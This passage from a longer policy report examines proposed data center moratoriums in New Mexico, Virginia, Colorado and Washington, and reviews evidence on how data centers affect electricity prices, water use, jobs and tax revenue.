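| January 19 | The session opens |
| February 18 | Last day to introduce most bills |
| March 20 | The session ends at noon |
| April 9 | Last day for the governor to sign bills passed at the end of the session |
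| June 18 | Most new laws can take effect |

A moratorium could take effect as soon as Haaland signed it if legislators declared an emergency and two-thirds of each chamber voted for it. With all 42 senators voting, supporters would need 28. Democrats won 26 Senate seats in 2024 for four-year terms, so even if every Democrat supported the bill, it would probably need at least two Republican votes.

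Without the emergency provision, the bill needs only an ordinary majority to pass, but the pause could begin no earlier than June 18. Developers would have almost three months after the session to seek county approvals or start construction. Haaland's order could hold back state permits during that time. To prevent a rush for local approvals, the sponsors could write an earlier cutoff date into the bill. Projects approved after that date would still have to wait once the law took effect.

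## Virginia, Colorado and Washington prepare for 2027

Legislators in Virginia, Colorado and Washington will consider new limits on data centers in sessions that open in January 2027. In Virginia, the country's largest data center market, one bill would halt state and local approvals for three years, but Governor Abigail Spanberger opposes a statewide pause. Colorado's legislators could not agree in 2026 on whether to attract data centers or regulate them, and the proposals for 2027 include a pause on hyperscale sites. Washington's governor, Bob Ferguson, wants stricter rules and an end to the state's last data center tax break, while an advocacy coalition wants to stop construction for three years.

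### Virginia's market and who earns from it

Virginia has more than 600 data centers, compared with about 50 in neighboring Maryland, according to Fox 5 DC's *Montgomery County considers 2-year data center moratorium bill*. Williamsburg Yorktown Daily's *Virginia lawmakers propose moratoriums on new data centers* (2026) reports a total of more than 680, including planned sites. At the end of 2025, Virginia had about 17 times the operating capacity of the New York–New Jersey market.

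WTKR's *Virginia state senator calls for data center moratorium* cites a common estimate that Virginia has 35% of the world's data centers. This figure may refer only to hyperscale data centers. It cannot be a count of all sites, since Virginia's 600 would be only about 13% of the 4,600 in the United States.

Most of the industry is in Northern Virginia, and Loudoun County earns the most from it. According to Fox 5 DC's *Data center plan*, the county is expected to collect about $1.2 billion in tax revenue from data centers this year, nearly 40% of its budget. That is roughly $2,700 per resident, compared with about $80 that the project rejected by Monterey Park's voters would have brought in.

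The Data Center Coalition says tax revenue from data centers pays for schools and public safety and lowers taxes for homeowners. US Representative Suhas Subramanyam, whose district includes Loudoun County, worries that local and state leaders are becoming too reliant on it. A pause on new data centers would not remove the revenue from existing ones, but computer equipment loses taxable value quickly, so the county depends on operators replacing it. They could probably still do so during a pause, because replacing servers in a finished building does not normally require a new site plan.

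Virginia's sales tax exemption for computers and software at qualifying data centers cost the state $1.6 billion in the most recent fiscal year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Data Center Tax Breaks Divide Lawmakers in Virginia Budget Talks* (2026). That is about $180 per resident. Residents of rural counties with no data centers share that cost but receive none of Loudoun's property tax revenue. Virginians may also pay more for electricity, a possibility the legislature's official study examined.

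### The dispute over the tax exemption

Virginia enacted the exemption in 2010 for operators that meet investment and job creation targets, and it is due to expire in 2035, according to DLA Piper's *Virginia General Assembly proposes to eliminate sales and use tax exemption* (2026). In February 2026 the Senate proposed ending it early, while the House of Delegates wanted to extend it but add restrictions. Democrats controlled both chambers, and this was the largest tax difference between their budgets.

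A special session on April 23 ended without progress. According to Whiteford's *Virginia Data Center Tax Reform*, legislators had by then discussed compromises that would tie the exemption to clean energy commitments, tax very large users on the energy they consume, or exempt fewer kinds of equipment. Josh Levi, president of the Data Center Coalition, said the industry had made two revenue proposals.

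House Minority Leader Terry Kilgore, a Republican, argued that the state had to keep its word: "We made promises to these data centers." This is a fair objection to taxing companies that built in Virginia because they expected the exemption to last until 2035. It does not apply to companies that have not chosen a site, so legislators could keep the exemption for existing operators and end it for new ones.

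On June 12, House leaders from both parties presented another budget as a compromise and urged the Senate to accept it. The budget dropped environmental standards for data centers and created a commission instead, according to WTOP News' *New House budget strips environmental standards for data centers in Va* (2026). The Senate had wanted to end the exemption, and for it this offer was in one respect weaker than the House's earlier one, because data centers do not have to meet standards that a commission recommends.

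Ending the tax exemption would affect the same projects as a moratorium, but companies could still build in Virginia at a higher cost. Some would probably pay the tax because the state already has a large network of data centers and fiber-optic cables.

### The moratorium bills

Delegate Irene Shin, a Democrat, introduced *House Bill No. 1515* in the Virginia General Assembly in January 2026. The bill would add a moratorium to the state law on local planning, barring local governments from giving final approval to a rezoning, special exception, special use permit, site plan or plan of development for a new data center of 1 megawatt or more.

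Shin's pause would end once utilities had met all pending requests to connect data centers to the grid, or on July 1, 2028, whichever came first. It would almost certainly last until the 2028 date, since utilities need years to build the lines and substations for so many large customers. If the bill passed in 2027 and took effect that July, the pause would last one year.

The House Rules Committee postponed HB 1515 to the 2027 session by voice vote on February 6, according to FastDemocracy's *HB 1515* (2026). Legislators can still consider it then, although the Virginia Conservation Network, an environmental coalition that supported the bill, lists it as defeated in *Bill of the Day*.

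On October 13, 2026, Senator Russet Perry, a Democrat from Loudoun County, released a broader bill, SB 843, which she filed with Senator Danica Roem, a Democrat from Prince William County. It would stop most of the same local approvals from July 1, 2027, to July 1, 2030. It would also bar the state from issuing any permit, certificate, license or other approval for a data center's development, grid connection, electric distribution service or on-site power generation, according to Potomac Local News' *Perry proposes statewide data center moratorium bill* (2026).

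Scott (2026) reports in *State senator calls for data center moratorium in Virginia* that the prohibition would cover every state agency, including the Department of Environmental Quality and the State Corporation Commission, which regulates utilities. News accounts of SB 843 mention no size limit and no exemption for partly approved projects.

Perry, who represents the county where the industry is largest, said it had grown "without guardrails" while families faced higher electric bills and new transmission lines near homes, schools and farms. She wants the state to stop "rubber-stamping" new data centers while it struggles to manage the existing ones. By contrast, Melanie Sachs argued in Maine that the state should act before the industry arrived.

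A pause also has some Republican support. In a letter to Spanberger, Senator Glen Sturtevant, a Republican from the Chesterfield County area, asked for an executive order halting approvals and development. He wrote that projects should not advance while Virginia is "still deciding whether they can be accommodated at all." An order could work faster than either bill, but it would leave zoning decisions to the counties.

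| Proposal | Sponsor | What would stop | Length | Size limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HB 1515 | Shin, Democrat | Local land use approvals | Until utilities meet pending requests, or July 1, 2028 | 1 megawatt |
| SB 843 | Perry and Roem, Democrats | Local land use approvals and all state approvals | July 1, 2027, to July 1, 2030 | None mentioned in news accounts |
| Request for an executive order | Sturtevant, Republican | Approvals and development | While the state decides on rules | Not specified |

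Both bills would give developers time to seek approvals before a halt begins. SB 843 became public more than eight months before its halt would start, and counties have continued to consider projects. Stafford County, for example, moved its hearings on data centers along Kings Highway to November 18. An earlier cutoff would prevent a rush for approvals, but a Virginia bill normally needs a four-fifths vote in each chamber to take effect before July 1.

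### A pause when the power is already contracted

A company building a data center in Virginia may sign for its electricity years before using any. Dominion Energy, the state's largest utility, divides the process into three stages. The customer first authorizes engineering work for a substation, then authorizes its construction, and finally signs an agreement for electric service, committing more money at each stage. In late 2025, Dominion told investors that data centers with about 47,000 megawatts of demand were in this process, more than four times the capacity then operating in Virginia.

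Developers will not build all of that, and many of the requests are still at the engineering stage. But building only a fifth would add 9,400 megawatts, nearly doubling the state's market. Many of these projects already have zoning approval, so a halt on new local approvals would do little to slow the growth in electricity demand before 2030.

Supporters of HB 1515 mainly cite the backlog. The Piedmont Environmental Council, a conservation group in Northern Virginia, points out in *Two Bills with potential to pause data center approvals* that many finished data centers are still waiting for power. The group says a pause would "let the infrastructure catch up." A pause would keep the backlog from growing, but customers already waiting would still need the same power plants and transmission lines.

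SB 843 could affect the line itself because it also covers state approvals and grid connections. The table shows how each bill would probably apply to four projects if it took effect on July 1, 2027.

| Project on that date | HB 1515 | SB 843 |
|---|---|---|
| Operating, with no expansion planned | No effect | No effect |
| Under construction, with local approvals but no state permit for its backup generators | Could continue | Could not get the permit |
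| Rezoned, with a power contract but no site plan | Would have to wait | Would have to wait |
| Still seeking a rezoning | Would have to wait | Would have to wait |

The second project is the hardest case for legislators. Its owner may have spent hundreds of millions of dollars and followed every rule in force when construction began. Exempting all such projects would be fairer to their owners, but in Virginia it could allow several years of data center growth. New York's bill exempts projects under construction, but that state has far fewer of them.

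SB 843 would also stop distribution lines and related projects that solely serve data centers, according to Williamsburg Yorktown Daily. Utilities often plan high-voltage lines that both supply data centers and improve service for a growing suburb. Because of the word "solely," those lines might go ahead during the moratorium, even though transmission lines are one of Perry's main complaints.

If a project were halted, someone would also have to pay for the equipment the utility had already ordered for it. In November 2025, Virginia's utility regulators approved a separate rate class for Dominion customers of 25 megawatts or more, starting in 2027. These customers must sign 14-year contracts and pay for at least 85% of the transmission and distribution capacity they reserve and at least 60% of the generation capacity.

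If the state prevented a data center from opening, the company would have a good argument for not paying, and Dominion might try to recover the cost from its other customers. Legislators could avoid this by specifying in SB 843 what happens to existing contracts.

### Spanberger's position and local pauses

Spanberger, a Democrat, has said that individual communities should decide whether to build or block data centers, according to Fox 5 DC's *Loudoun County weighs data center pause as Spanberger opposes statewide ban*. In September she presented a plan to reduce secrecy around the projects but did not include a moratorium, according to Williamsburg Yorktown Daily's *Spanberger takes aim at data center secrecy* (2026).

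Spanberger's position is hard to reconcile with Bommarito's finding that Virginia's local governments are not allowed to adopt moratoriums. Some have done so anyway. Fluvanna County approved a pause in September 2025 while it considered new zoning rules, and the Chesapeake City Council approved an eight-month pause in July 2026, according to w.media's *Data center capital Loudoun County moves to pause new data center builds*. If Spanberger wants communities to decide, she could support a bill that clearly gives them this power, as South Dakota's law does.

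In July 2026 Loudoun County was considering a data center pause until 2027, when its staff expect to finish further rules for siting, substations, on-site power, noise and building heights. The county began requiring special exceptions for data centers in March 2025, and staff have been working on the further rules since that September. The county was also considering changes to its grandfathering policies, which let some projects proceed under older rules. Those changes could affect more construction than the pause because many sites already have approval.

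Maryland counties have more freedom to act than Virginia's because the state gives them home rule. In June, Montgomery County paused new permit applications for six months, and in early July, Prince George's County adopted a two-year moratorium, according to Venable's *Data Center Moratoria Spread Across the DMV* (2026). Frederick and Baltimore counties have also adopted pauses.

These measures weaken one of the industry's usual arguments against local moratoriums. Khara Boender of the Data Center Coalition warned that a moratorium in Montgomery County would send projects to "surrounding localities that are more welcoming." Several of those localities have now paused data centers themselves. Companies can still go to other states, but a site in Ohio or Texas is a poor substitute for users who need their computers close to the networks and customers around Washington, D.C.

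Spanberger and legislators have options besides a pause. Virginia's legislature considered 61 data center bills in 2026, according to Latitude Media (2026), and sent 15 of them to the governor, MultiState found. One of them, HB 496, requires water utilities to report how much water they supply to data centers each month. SB 94, which Spanberger signed, concerns where data centers can go and incorporated another bill's proposal for noise studies near homes and schools.

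Virginia legislators postponed HB 591 to 2027 along with HB 1515. HB 591 would make it state policy for large data centers to "pay their fair share" of infrastructure costs. State budget analysts warned that the policy could raise companies' costs and cause some to leave the state, according to Axios' *How Virginia is trying to keep data centers off your power bill* (2026). A policy statement is weaker than a rate that regulators have already approved, so the bill's effect would depend on how agencies applied it.

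Roem and Spanberger also agree on a study of demand response, in which large customers reduce their electricity use when the grid is under strain. Roem told Cardinal News that the governor's energy platform repeated her proposal "word for word" (*New governor could see new versions of old bills*, 2026). Demand response could be especially useful in Virginia because, unlike a moratorium, it applies to existing data centers.

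Hundreds of people rallied in Richmond for a moratorium on October 24, citing energy costs and environmental harm (Nwoko, 2026, *Rally in Richmond to stop Virginia data centers*). The General Assembly convenes on January 13, 2027. If it passes either bill, Spanberger can sign it, veto it or return it with amendments. An override would require two-thirds of the members present in each chamber, or 67 delegates and 27 senators if all members were present. Voters will elect all 140 legislators in November 2027.

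### Colorado's competing bills

Colorado has a much smaller data center industry than Virginia, and its legislators debated in 2026 whether they wanted it to grow. Two data center bills died. HB 1030 would have offered data centers a long exemption from state sales tax on their equipment, and SB 102 would have set rules for large data centers on electricity costs, clean power and reporting.

The conditions in HB 1030 would have applied only to companies that applied for the tax break, while SB 102 would have applied whether or not a company sought one. Supporters of incentives feared that mandatory rules would send projects elsewhere. Opponents of incentives saw no reason to give up tax revenue for an industry that might raise electricity bills, especially when the state was already cutting its budget. The cost of Virginia's exemption gave their argument some support.

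The failure left Colorado without either policy, and at least 18 local governments there have adopted their own pauses, by one count. Because cities and counties in Colorado can stop new projects without waiting for the legislature, a statewide moratorium is less urgent there than in Virginia for residents who want a pause and whose local officials agree. It would matter more to people living near a county that welcomes data centers.

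Proposals in Colorado for 2027 include a statewide pause on hyperscale sites. The state would have fewer half-finished projects to exempt than Virginia, and a pause would affect fewer local budgets. But Colorado would give up more potential growth relative to the size of its current industry. Legislators who supported HB 1030 can argue that a state trying to build an industry needs to be open when companies are choosing sites, and that a company that builds in Wyoming or Texas in 2027 will not move to Colorado in 2028.

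Phil Weiser, a Democrat and Colorado's attorney general, takes office as governor on January 12, 2027. The legislature must convene by January 13 and can meet for up to 120 days.

### Ferguson's rules for Washington

On November 30, 2026, Ferguson announced his plan with Representative Beth Doglio, who chairs the House energy committee, and Senator Victoria Hunt. All three are Democrats. Ferguson said he wanted "the most comprehensive data center regulations" in the country and was confident the legislature would pass them in 2027. Sundberg (2026), in *Ferguson Backs Data Center Regulations, Advocates Push Moratorium*, reports that the bill is not final but that the sponsors are discussing four kinds of rules:

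- **Electricity costs.** Developers would pay for their electricity in a way that did not raise other customers' rates.
- **Water.** Data centers would have to meet higher standards for water use.
- **Clean energy.** Data centers would have to help the state meet its goals. Washington law requires utilities to supply only renewable or other carbon-free electricity by 2045.
- **Transparency.** Operators would report their electricity and water use, and public agencies could not sign nondisclosure agreements about data center projects.

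The nondisclosure rule would go further than Florida's 12-month limit on confidentiality. Such a rule would have barred Doña Ana County, New Mexico, from promising to keep Oracle's name secret before the county's vote on Project Jupiter, though the developer might still have withheld it.

Doglio and Hunt's proposals resemble HB 2515, which failed in the Senate earlier in 2026 after intense lobbying by Amazon and Microsoft. Both companies are based in the Seattle area, which gives them more influence in the state than an outside developer would have. Ferguson's public support improves the new bill's chances, but the same companies will probably lobby against it.

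Ferguson's budget will also propose saving $25 million a year by ending what he described as almost the only data center tax break left. Legislators ended an exemption for replacement equipment earlier in 2026, saving about $50 million a year. Virginia's exemption costs 64 times as much as the one Ferguson wants to end, so repealing it would save the state far more but also give companies more reason to fight the repeal.

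The governor's figures put the combined savings from Washington's two repeals at $75 million, but Front and Centered, an environmental justice organization, found that companies reported almost $200 million in data center tax breaks for 2025. Ferguson's office did not answer Sundberg's question about the difference. Part of it could be local sales tax, if the governor's figures count only the state's share, or existing data centers could keep some benefits after the repeal. Until the state explains the difference, legislators cannot be sure that the plan would end all the tax breaks.

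### The call for a construction moratorium in Washington

A coalition of environmental and economic justice groups wants a three-year moratorium on all new data center construction. Environmental justice advocates, who focus on communities that already have more pollution or fewer resources than others, say a moratorium is needed to protect those at risk from data centers.

Ferguson's plan addresses costs that spread across the state, such as higher electricity rates. It would do less about a data center's effects on its neighbors. In Quincy, a farm town in central Washington where Microsoft and other companies have built large campuses since the 2000s, residents live near many diesel backup generators. Fair electricity rates would not reduce the generators' exhaust, and residents could read a report on a data center's water use but would still have no power to refuse that use.

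HB 2515's failure is another reason to want a moratorium. Without one, developers benefit from delay because they can continue under the current rules if legislators weaken or reject the new bill. Under a moratorium, developers would want the legislature to finish its work, though the state might then rush it, as campaigners in New York fear.

The argument against a three-year pause is that Ferguson and the sponsors already know roughly which rules they want. If the legislature passed those rules in April 2027, agencies and utilities could probably put them into effect before 2030. A shorter pause on the largest projects could give them enough time, but it would not satisfy advocates who doubt that any of the proposed rules would make a data center acceptable in a community that already has too much pollution.

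Washington also differs from Virginia because much of its electricity comes from hydroelectric dams, which cannot easily expand to meet new demand. When a data center uses more of that cheap power, the utility has to buy or build a more expensive source for its next customer. Stopping construction of new data centers would preserve the remaining supply for homes and other businesses, but it would not reduce the power that existing data centers use.

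Ferguson has to release his budget by December 20, 2026. The legislature convenes on January 11, 2027, for a session that can last up to 105 days, until April 25.

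## Evidence on electricity bills, water and jobs

Supporters of a pause say data centers raise electricity bills, strain water supplies and create few lasting jobs. Opponents say a pause drives away construction work and tax revenue. Researchers have studied electricity prices most closely. They estimate that data centers had only a small effect on household bills through 2025, and one study found that they lowered bills. Wholesale costs are a greater concern, especially in the mid-Atlantic, where unbuilt data centers already add billions of dollars. A pause would come too late to undo most of those charges, and it could lower future ones only if it kept projects off the regional grid, not just out of one state.

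### How a data center changes other customers' bills

In much of the country, an electricity bill pays mainly for the grid's lines and substations, the energy that power plants generate, and capacity. Capacity is a plant owner's promise that the plant will be available when demand is highest.

A data center can raise or lower grid costs per customer. It may need new lines, but it also buys a lot of electricity, which spreads the cost of the existing grid over more sales. It raises energy prices in the short run because grid operators run the cheapest plants first, and the most expensive plant they need usually sets the price for all of them. Capacity also becomes more expensive when demand grows faster than companies can build plants.

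Suppose a utility sells 10 million megawatt-hours a year and spends $600 million a year on its grid, or $60 per megawatt-hour. Its customers' demand peaks at 2,000 megawatts. A new data center would buy 2 million megawatt-hours a year and need new lines costing $60 million a year. It would also raise the regional price of energy by $2 per megawatt-hour and the price of capacity by $55 per megawatt per day. (These figures are illustrative. One data center would rarely move regional prices this much, but several could.)

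The utility can now divide $660 million of grid costs by 12 million megawatt-hours, which comes to $55 each. A household that uses 10 megawatt-hours a year saves $50. The higher capacity price costs the utility's existing customers about $40 million a year, or $40 for that household, and the higher energy price adds $20. The household ends up paying $10 more. Other outcomes are much worse for it:

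| What happens | Grid | Capacity | Energy | Change in yearly bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The data center opens in the utility's area | −$50 | +$40 | +$20 | +$10 |
| It opens there, but the new lines cost $180 million a year | +$50 | +$40 | +$20 | +$110 |
| It opens in another utility's area on the same regional grid | $0 | +$40 | +$20 | +$60 |
| The utility builds the lines and the region buys the capacity, but the data center never opens | +$60 | +$40 | $0 | +$100 |
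| The company builds in a different region | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Only the utility that serves a data center gains from the extra sales, but customers across the region pay the higher prices. A state that turns a project away can therefore leave its residents worse off if the project moves to a neighboring state. Large-load contracts like Oklahoma's can prevent most of the increases in the grid column, but not the increase in regional prices.

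### What studies of retail prices found

The result most favorable to the industry comes from *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (Watten, Bistline and Blanford, 2026), a study led by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which utilities largely fund. The study estimates that data centers lowered average US electricity prices between 2015 and 2024, and that doubling a state's data center capacity reduced household prices by about 4%. The average customer lived in a state where capacity grew by 160% from 2019 to 2024, which implies prices about 6% lower than without that growth.

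A simple comparison of states could not show how data centers affect electricity prices, because developers may choose states where they expect power to stay cheap. Watten and colleagues therefore used the length of interstate highway that a 1947 federal plan gave each state. Companies later laid much of their fiber-optic cable along those highways, and the cable attracted data centers. Once the researchers account for population and economic output, the plan should have little other effect on recent electricity prices.

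But highway length predicts data center growth only weakly. It scored 7.8 on the usual measure of predictive strength, and economists generally want at least 10. A test designed for weak predictors still ruled out a price increase. States with long planned highways may also have had slower price growth for unrelated reasons, which is harder to rule out. The result held without California, where wildfire costs pushed up prices.

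Because the method compares states with one another, it also cannot detect an increase that affects all of them, such as one caused by higher natural gas prices. Watten and colleagues acknowledge this in a summary of the study. They also warn that the savings depend on the grid adding capacity cheaply, and that larger AI sites could reverse the effect.

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) reached the opposite conclusion from utility data for 2010 to 2024, estimating that data centers raised household electricity prices by 2.1%, according to EconoTimes' *MIT Paper Estimates Data Centers Raised U.S. Residential Power Rates 2.1%* (2026). The average increase was 5.6% at investor-owned utilities, smaller at publicly owned ones, and zero at customer-owned cooperatives. Prices also rose more in states that have deregulated power generation, where utilities buy much of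 their electricity at market prices.

The EPRI and MIT studies both cover household prices over many of the same years, but their results conflict. One compares states and the other compares utilities, but that does not obviously explain the gap between a 2% increase and a 6% decrease. Until someone explains it, neither side can treat the direction of the effect through 2024 as settled. Both estimates are small compared with the overall rise in average US rates, which was about 5% a year from 2021 to 2024.

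A third group, Vishrut Rana, Christian Kaps and Serguei Netessine of Harvard and the University of Pennsylvania, studied 385 data centers and the 42 utilities that serve them. They estimated what prices would have been without the capacity added between 2020 and 2025 (Nordqvist, 2026, *Data centers had different effects on industrial and household power prices*). The added capacity raised household prices by $1.70 per megawatt-hour and industrial prices by $5.40. That was about 4% of the total household increase over the period and 15% of the industrial increase.

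The increases came from colocation centers, which rent space to other businesses. The researchers found no discernible increase from data centers belonging to the largest technology companies. Netessine held a research position with Amazon until April 2026, which Harvard discloses, and the companies did not fund the work. If the finding holds up, it is a problem for moratoriums that start at 50 or 100 megawatts, because a size limit does not distinguish a colocation company from Google. Household electricity prices also rose less at utilities that had experience with large industrial customers.

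State-level patterns are consistent with the EPRI study. *Factors influencing recent trends in retail electricity prices in the United States*, a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory study by Wiser, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues, found that states with growing demand tended to have smaller price increases. This is a correlation, and cheap power may have attracted the demand. The consulting firm E3 notes in *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026) that this pattern did not hold in the region served by PJM Interconnection, the largest US grid operator.

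### Capacity costs in the PJM region

PJM runs the grid in 13 Mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states and the District of Columbia, including nearly all of Virginia. It normally buys capacity three years ahead, in auctions based on its forecast of demand. The price rose from $28.92 per megawatt per day for the year starting in June 2024 to $269.92 for the following year, according to *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026), published by the state of New Jersey. It has been at least $325 in every auction since. A town with a peak demand of 100 megawatts would have paid about $1.1 million for capacity in the year starting in June 2024 and $11.9 million at the latest price, even if it had no data center.

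Joseph Bowring heads Monitoring Analytics, the independent monitor of PJM's markets. He attributes $6.3 billion of the $16.4 billion in capacity charges from the latest auction to data centers, the trade publication Utility Dive reported. Over the last four auctions, the amount attributed to data centers was $29.4 billion, or 46% of all capacity charges.

Much of this money pays for demand that does not exist yet. Utility Dive reported that the monitor linked $6.5 billion in the December 2025 auction to data centers, including $6.2 billion for unbuilt sites that might open by the delivery year. If those sites never open, customers will have paid higher prices to prepare for them.

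Data centers are not the only cause of higher electricity costs. Monitoring Analytics (2026) calculated that wholesale power in PJM cost 50.3% more in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier. Its figures imply that energy accounted for about 60% of that increase and capacity for about a third. Monitoring Analytics also says data centers did not cause all of the increase in capacity costs. Fuel prices and the weather affect energy costs, and plant retirements can make capacity scarce.

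Electricity in PJM cost $116.53 per megawatt-hour from January to July 2026, including $10.48 in capacity costs attributed to data centers (Utility Dive, 2026). Their full effect is probably larger, since Bowring says they have also raised energy and transmission costs.

Google, Meta, Microsoft and other companies promised at the White House in March 2026 to protect consumers from such increases. Bowring says they cannot keep that promise under PJM's current rules, because a single auction sets the price for everyone. He wants data centers to contract for their own power plants or buy capacity in a separate auction under 15-year contracts. Either change would address the regional price directly, which a state moratorium cannot do.

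### Why the estimates differ

Some of the disagreement comes from comparing wholesale prices with retail prices. *Processing Power* (Kay, Reaser and Taylor, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, models power plants hour by hour in 23 connected US markets. It estimates that by 2025 data centers had raised wholesale prices by 6.9% nationally and 15% in northern Virginia. Because regions trade electricity, prices also rose in places with few data centers.

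Household prices can rise much less than wholesale prices, or even fall, because wholesale power is only part of a bill and the extra sales help pay for the grid. Kay and colleagues also found that about half of the additional payments went to power plants that would have run anyway. A regulated utility that owns its plants may return some of that money to customers through lower rates, while independent plant owners keep it. This could help explain why the MIT researchers found larger effects in deregulated states.

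Researchers also define a fair share of costs differently. Virginia's Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission (JLARC) concluded in *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024) that data centers were paying the full cost of their service, but that growth would probably raise other customers' costs, according to JLARC's summary slides. Cheng Feng and Fengqi You of Cornell University estimated that in 2025 data centers paid $3.12 billion, or 38%, of the $8.25 billion in grid infrastructure costs linked to their growth. Residents paid most of the rest, according to Bot Mutiny's *Cornell Study* (2026).

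Both findings can be correct. Under ordinary utility rules, all customers share the cost of a line that serves all of them, even if the utility would not have built it without data centers. A data center can therefore pay its full share under those rules and still pay much less than the cost it caused. The findings also cover different periods and places. The Cornell researchers looked at four large grids from 2020 to 2025, when annual investment in transmission lines rose from $2 billion to $34 billion. Lower-income and rural households bore a disproportionate share of the burden, according to CBS News' *Rising energy costs from AI data centers land hardest on lower income* (2026).

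Utilities can also shift costs through private contracts. *Extracting Profits from the Public*, a Harvard study (Martin and Peskoe 2025), explains how utilities that compete for large technology companies can offer them discounts and recover the money through other customers' rates. The study does not show how often this happens.

The table converts five estimates to a yearly bill for an average home using 10,500 kilowatt-hours. For the two percentage estimates, it uses the average US price in July 2026, 18.31 cents per kilowatt-hour.

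| Estimate | Region and period | Difference in yearly bill | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watten and colleagues | US states, 2019–2024 | About $120 lower | Misses increases that reach every state |
| MIT researchers, in EconoTimes | US utilities, 2010–2024 | About $40 higher | Ends before the recent rise in PJM capacity prices |
| Rana, Kaps and Netessine, in Nordqvist | 42 utilities, 2020–2025 | About $18 higher | May not apply to other utilities |
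| PJM's market monitor, in Utility Dive | PJM, January–July 2026 | About $110 higher | Counts only capacity, and assumes households pay all of it |
| JLARC, in Axios' *Richmond's data center boom could raise your power bill* (2025) | Dominion Energy customers, by 2040 | $168 to $444 higher | A forecast that assumes growth without constraints |

The higher figures are mostly for later years and for places with many data centers. That fits the EPRI researchers' warning about supply, but it does not prove that bills everywhere will follow. When Rutgers University researchers asked whether data centers were raising household bills in New Jersey, which is in PJM, their answer was "mostly not yet," according to Tuvel (2026), in *Are Data Centers Raising New Jersey’s Electric Bills?*

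Past results may also be a poor guide because the industry is growing fast. E3's *The Load Factor Effect* (2026) notes that data centers' share of US electricity rose from 1.9% in 2018 to 4.4% in 2023. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory expects it to reach 11.8% by 2030, with a range of 9.5% to 15.3%. Possible bill increases over the next few years are therefore a stronger reason for a pause than what most households have paid so far.

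### Water

JLARC found that data centers' water use in Virginia was sustainable and that state regulation would keep it so. *The Future of Data Centers*, an article by the consultant EntreWorks which discusses the study, said that effects on water would "skyrocket," but JLARC's own summary does not support that. JLARC's finding is weak evidence about New Mexico, because Virginia is fairly wet and has its own permit system.

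A statewide or national total can also obscure a local shortage. Data centers may use a small share of a state's water but still use too much for one aquifer or a small town's treatment plant. Residents of St. Charles, Missouri, for example, were worried about one well field.

Cooling accounts for most of the water a data center uses on site. Nearly all the electricity that computers use turns into heat, and evaporating a gallon of water removes about 2.5 kilowatt-hours of it. A 100-megawatt data center running at full power and cooled entirely by evaporation would therefore use about 940,000 gallons a day, roughly as much as 3,000 homes.

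Generating the electricity also uses water. A gas plant with cooling towers evaporates roughly 200 gallons per megawatt-hour, so supplying the same data center would take another 480,000 gallons a day. Wind and solar power use almost none. Developers leave out this water when they report only on-site use. However, the power plant may draw from a different river basin, so adding the two figures may overstate the strain on the host town.

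Dry cooling uses fans, and often refrigeration, in place of evaporation. Suppose it saves the 940,000 gallons a day but needs an extra 10 megawatts on average. A gas plant would evaporate about 48,000 gallons a day to supply that power, so total water use, including the power plant's, would still fall by about 63%, from 1.42 million gallons a day to 528,000. But dry cooling needs the most extra power on hot days, when the grid has the least spare capacity, so it suits places short of water better than places short of power. If the extra demand reached 25 megawatts at those times, the capacity to cover it would cost about $3 million a year at PJM's latest price.

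Developers often promise closed-loop cooling, as Project Jupiter's have in New Mexico, but a site's water use also depends on how the loop releases its heat. With a dry cooler the site uses little water, while with a cooling tower it can use a great deal. Deb Haaland's plan calls for closed-loop systems, so any New Mexico law would need to cover both the loop and the equipment that releases its heat.

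A yearly average can also mislead local officials. A data center that uses evaporative cooling mainly in summer might average 250,000 gallons of water a day but need 940,000 on the hottest day. A town with 500,000 gallons a day to spare would appear to have enough but run short in a heat wave. Unless the developer paid, the town would have to buy pumps and treatment equipment that sit idle most of the year. Towns need the peak-day figure, which South Dakota's twice-yearly reports and Virginia's monthly ones may not show.

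Iris Stewart-Frey's team found that data center developers in California rarely disclose their water use, which makes it hard for researchers to check developers' promises. This supports mandatory disclosure, and local pauses where water is already short, more than a statewide halt that also covers places with ample water.

### Jobs and tax revenue

JLARC also produced the industry's best-known economic figures. It found that data centers supported 74,000 jobs, $5.5 billion in labor income (about $74,000 per job) and $9.1 billion in annual economic output in Virginia, according to the Virginia Association of Counties' *Comprehensive JLARC Study on Data Centers Highlights Positive Impacts to Virginia Economy*.

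Critics say data centers create few permanent jobs. Most of the economic activity comes from construction, and a typical data center employs fewer than 50 people once it is running, according to EntreWorks. JLARC counted about 340 data centers in Virginia. If each employed 50 people, the total would be 17,000, less than a quarter of the 74,000 jobs.

Construction jobs in northern Virginia have lasted for years because one project has followed another. A small county with one project cannot expect the same. Job totals like JLARC's usually do not subtract the work that the same electricians and pipefitters would otherwise have found. Where skilled workers are scarce, some data center projects draw workers away from housing or factory construction.

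The best evidence for the industry on tax revenue comes from Loudoun County, which got 31% of its tax revenue from data centers around the time of the JLARC study. The law firm Latham & Watkins argues in *The Rise in Data Centers and Energy Bills* (2026) that lower property taxes could offset higher utility bills for households. It reports that some communities in Washington State used the revenue to cut tax rates and improve city services.

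The tax cut helps offset any increase in electricity bills for homeowners in the host community, but a household in the next county may pay more for electricity without receiving a tax cut. Renters may not benefit much unless landlords pass on the savings.

Critics' strongest figure is the $1.6 billion that Virginia's sales tax exemption cost the state in the most recent fiscal year. That is about $22,000 a year for each of the 74,000 jobs JLARC counted, though the current cost per job is probably somewhat lower because the industry has grown since then. If the state collected 5 cents in tax on every dollar of the $9.1 billion in output, it would recover $455 million, less than a third of what it gave up.

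This comparison assumes that companies would have built in Virginia anyway and paid the tax. If none of them would have come without the exemption, the state lost nothing by offering it. Probably only some of them would have come without it. Applied Digital gave up its South Dakota site over incentives, but Gemini kept its plans in Sioux Falls without them.

A moratorium leaves existing data centers running, so the jobs lost would mainly be in future construction. Those losses may take a year or more to appear because crews continue working on projects already approved.

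### What a pause changes

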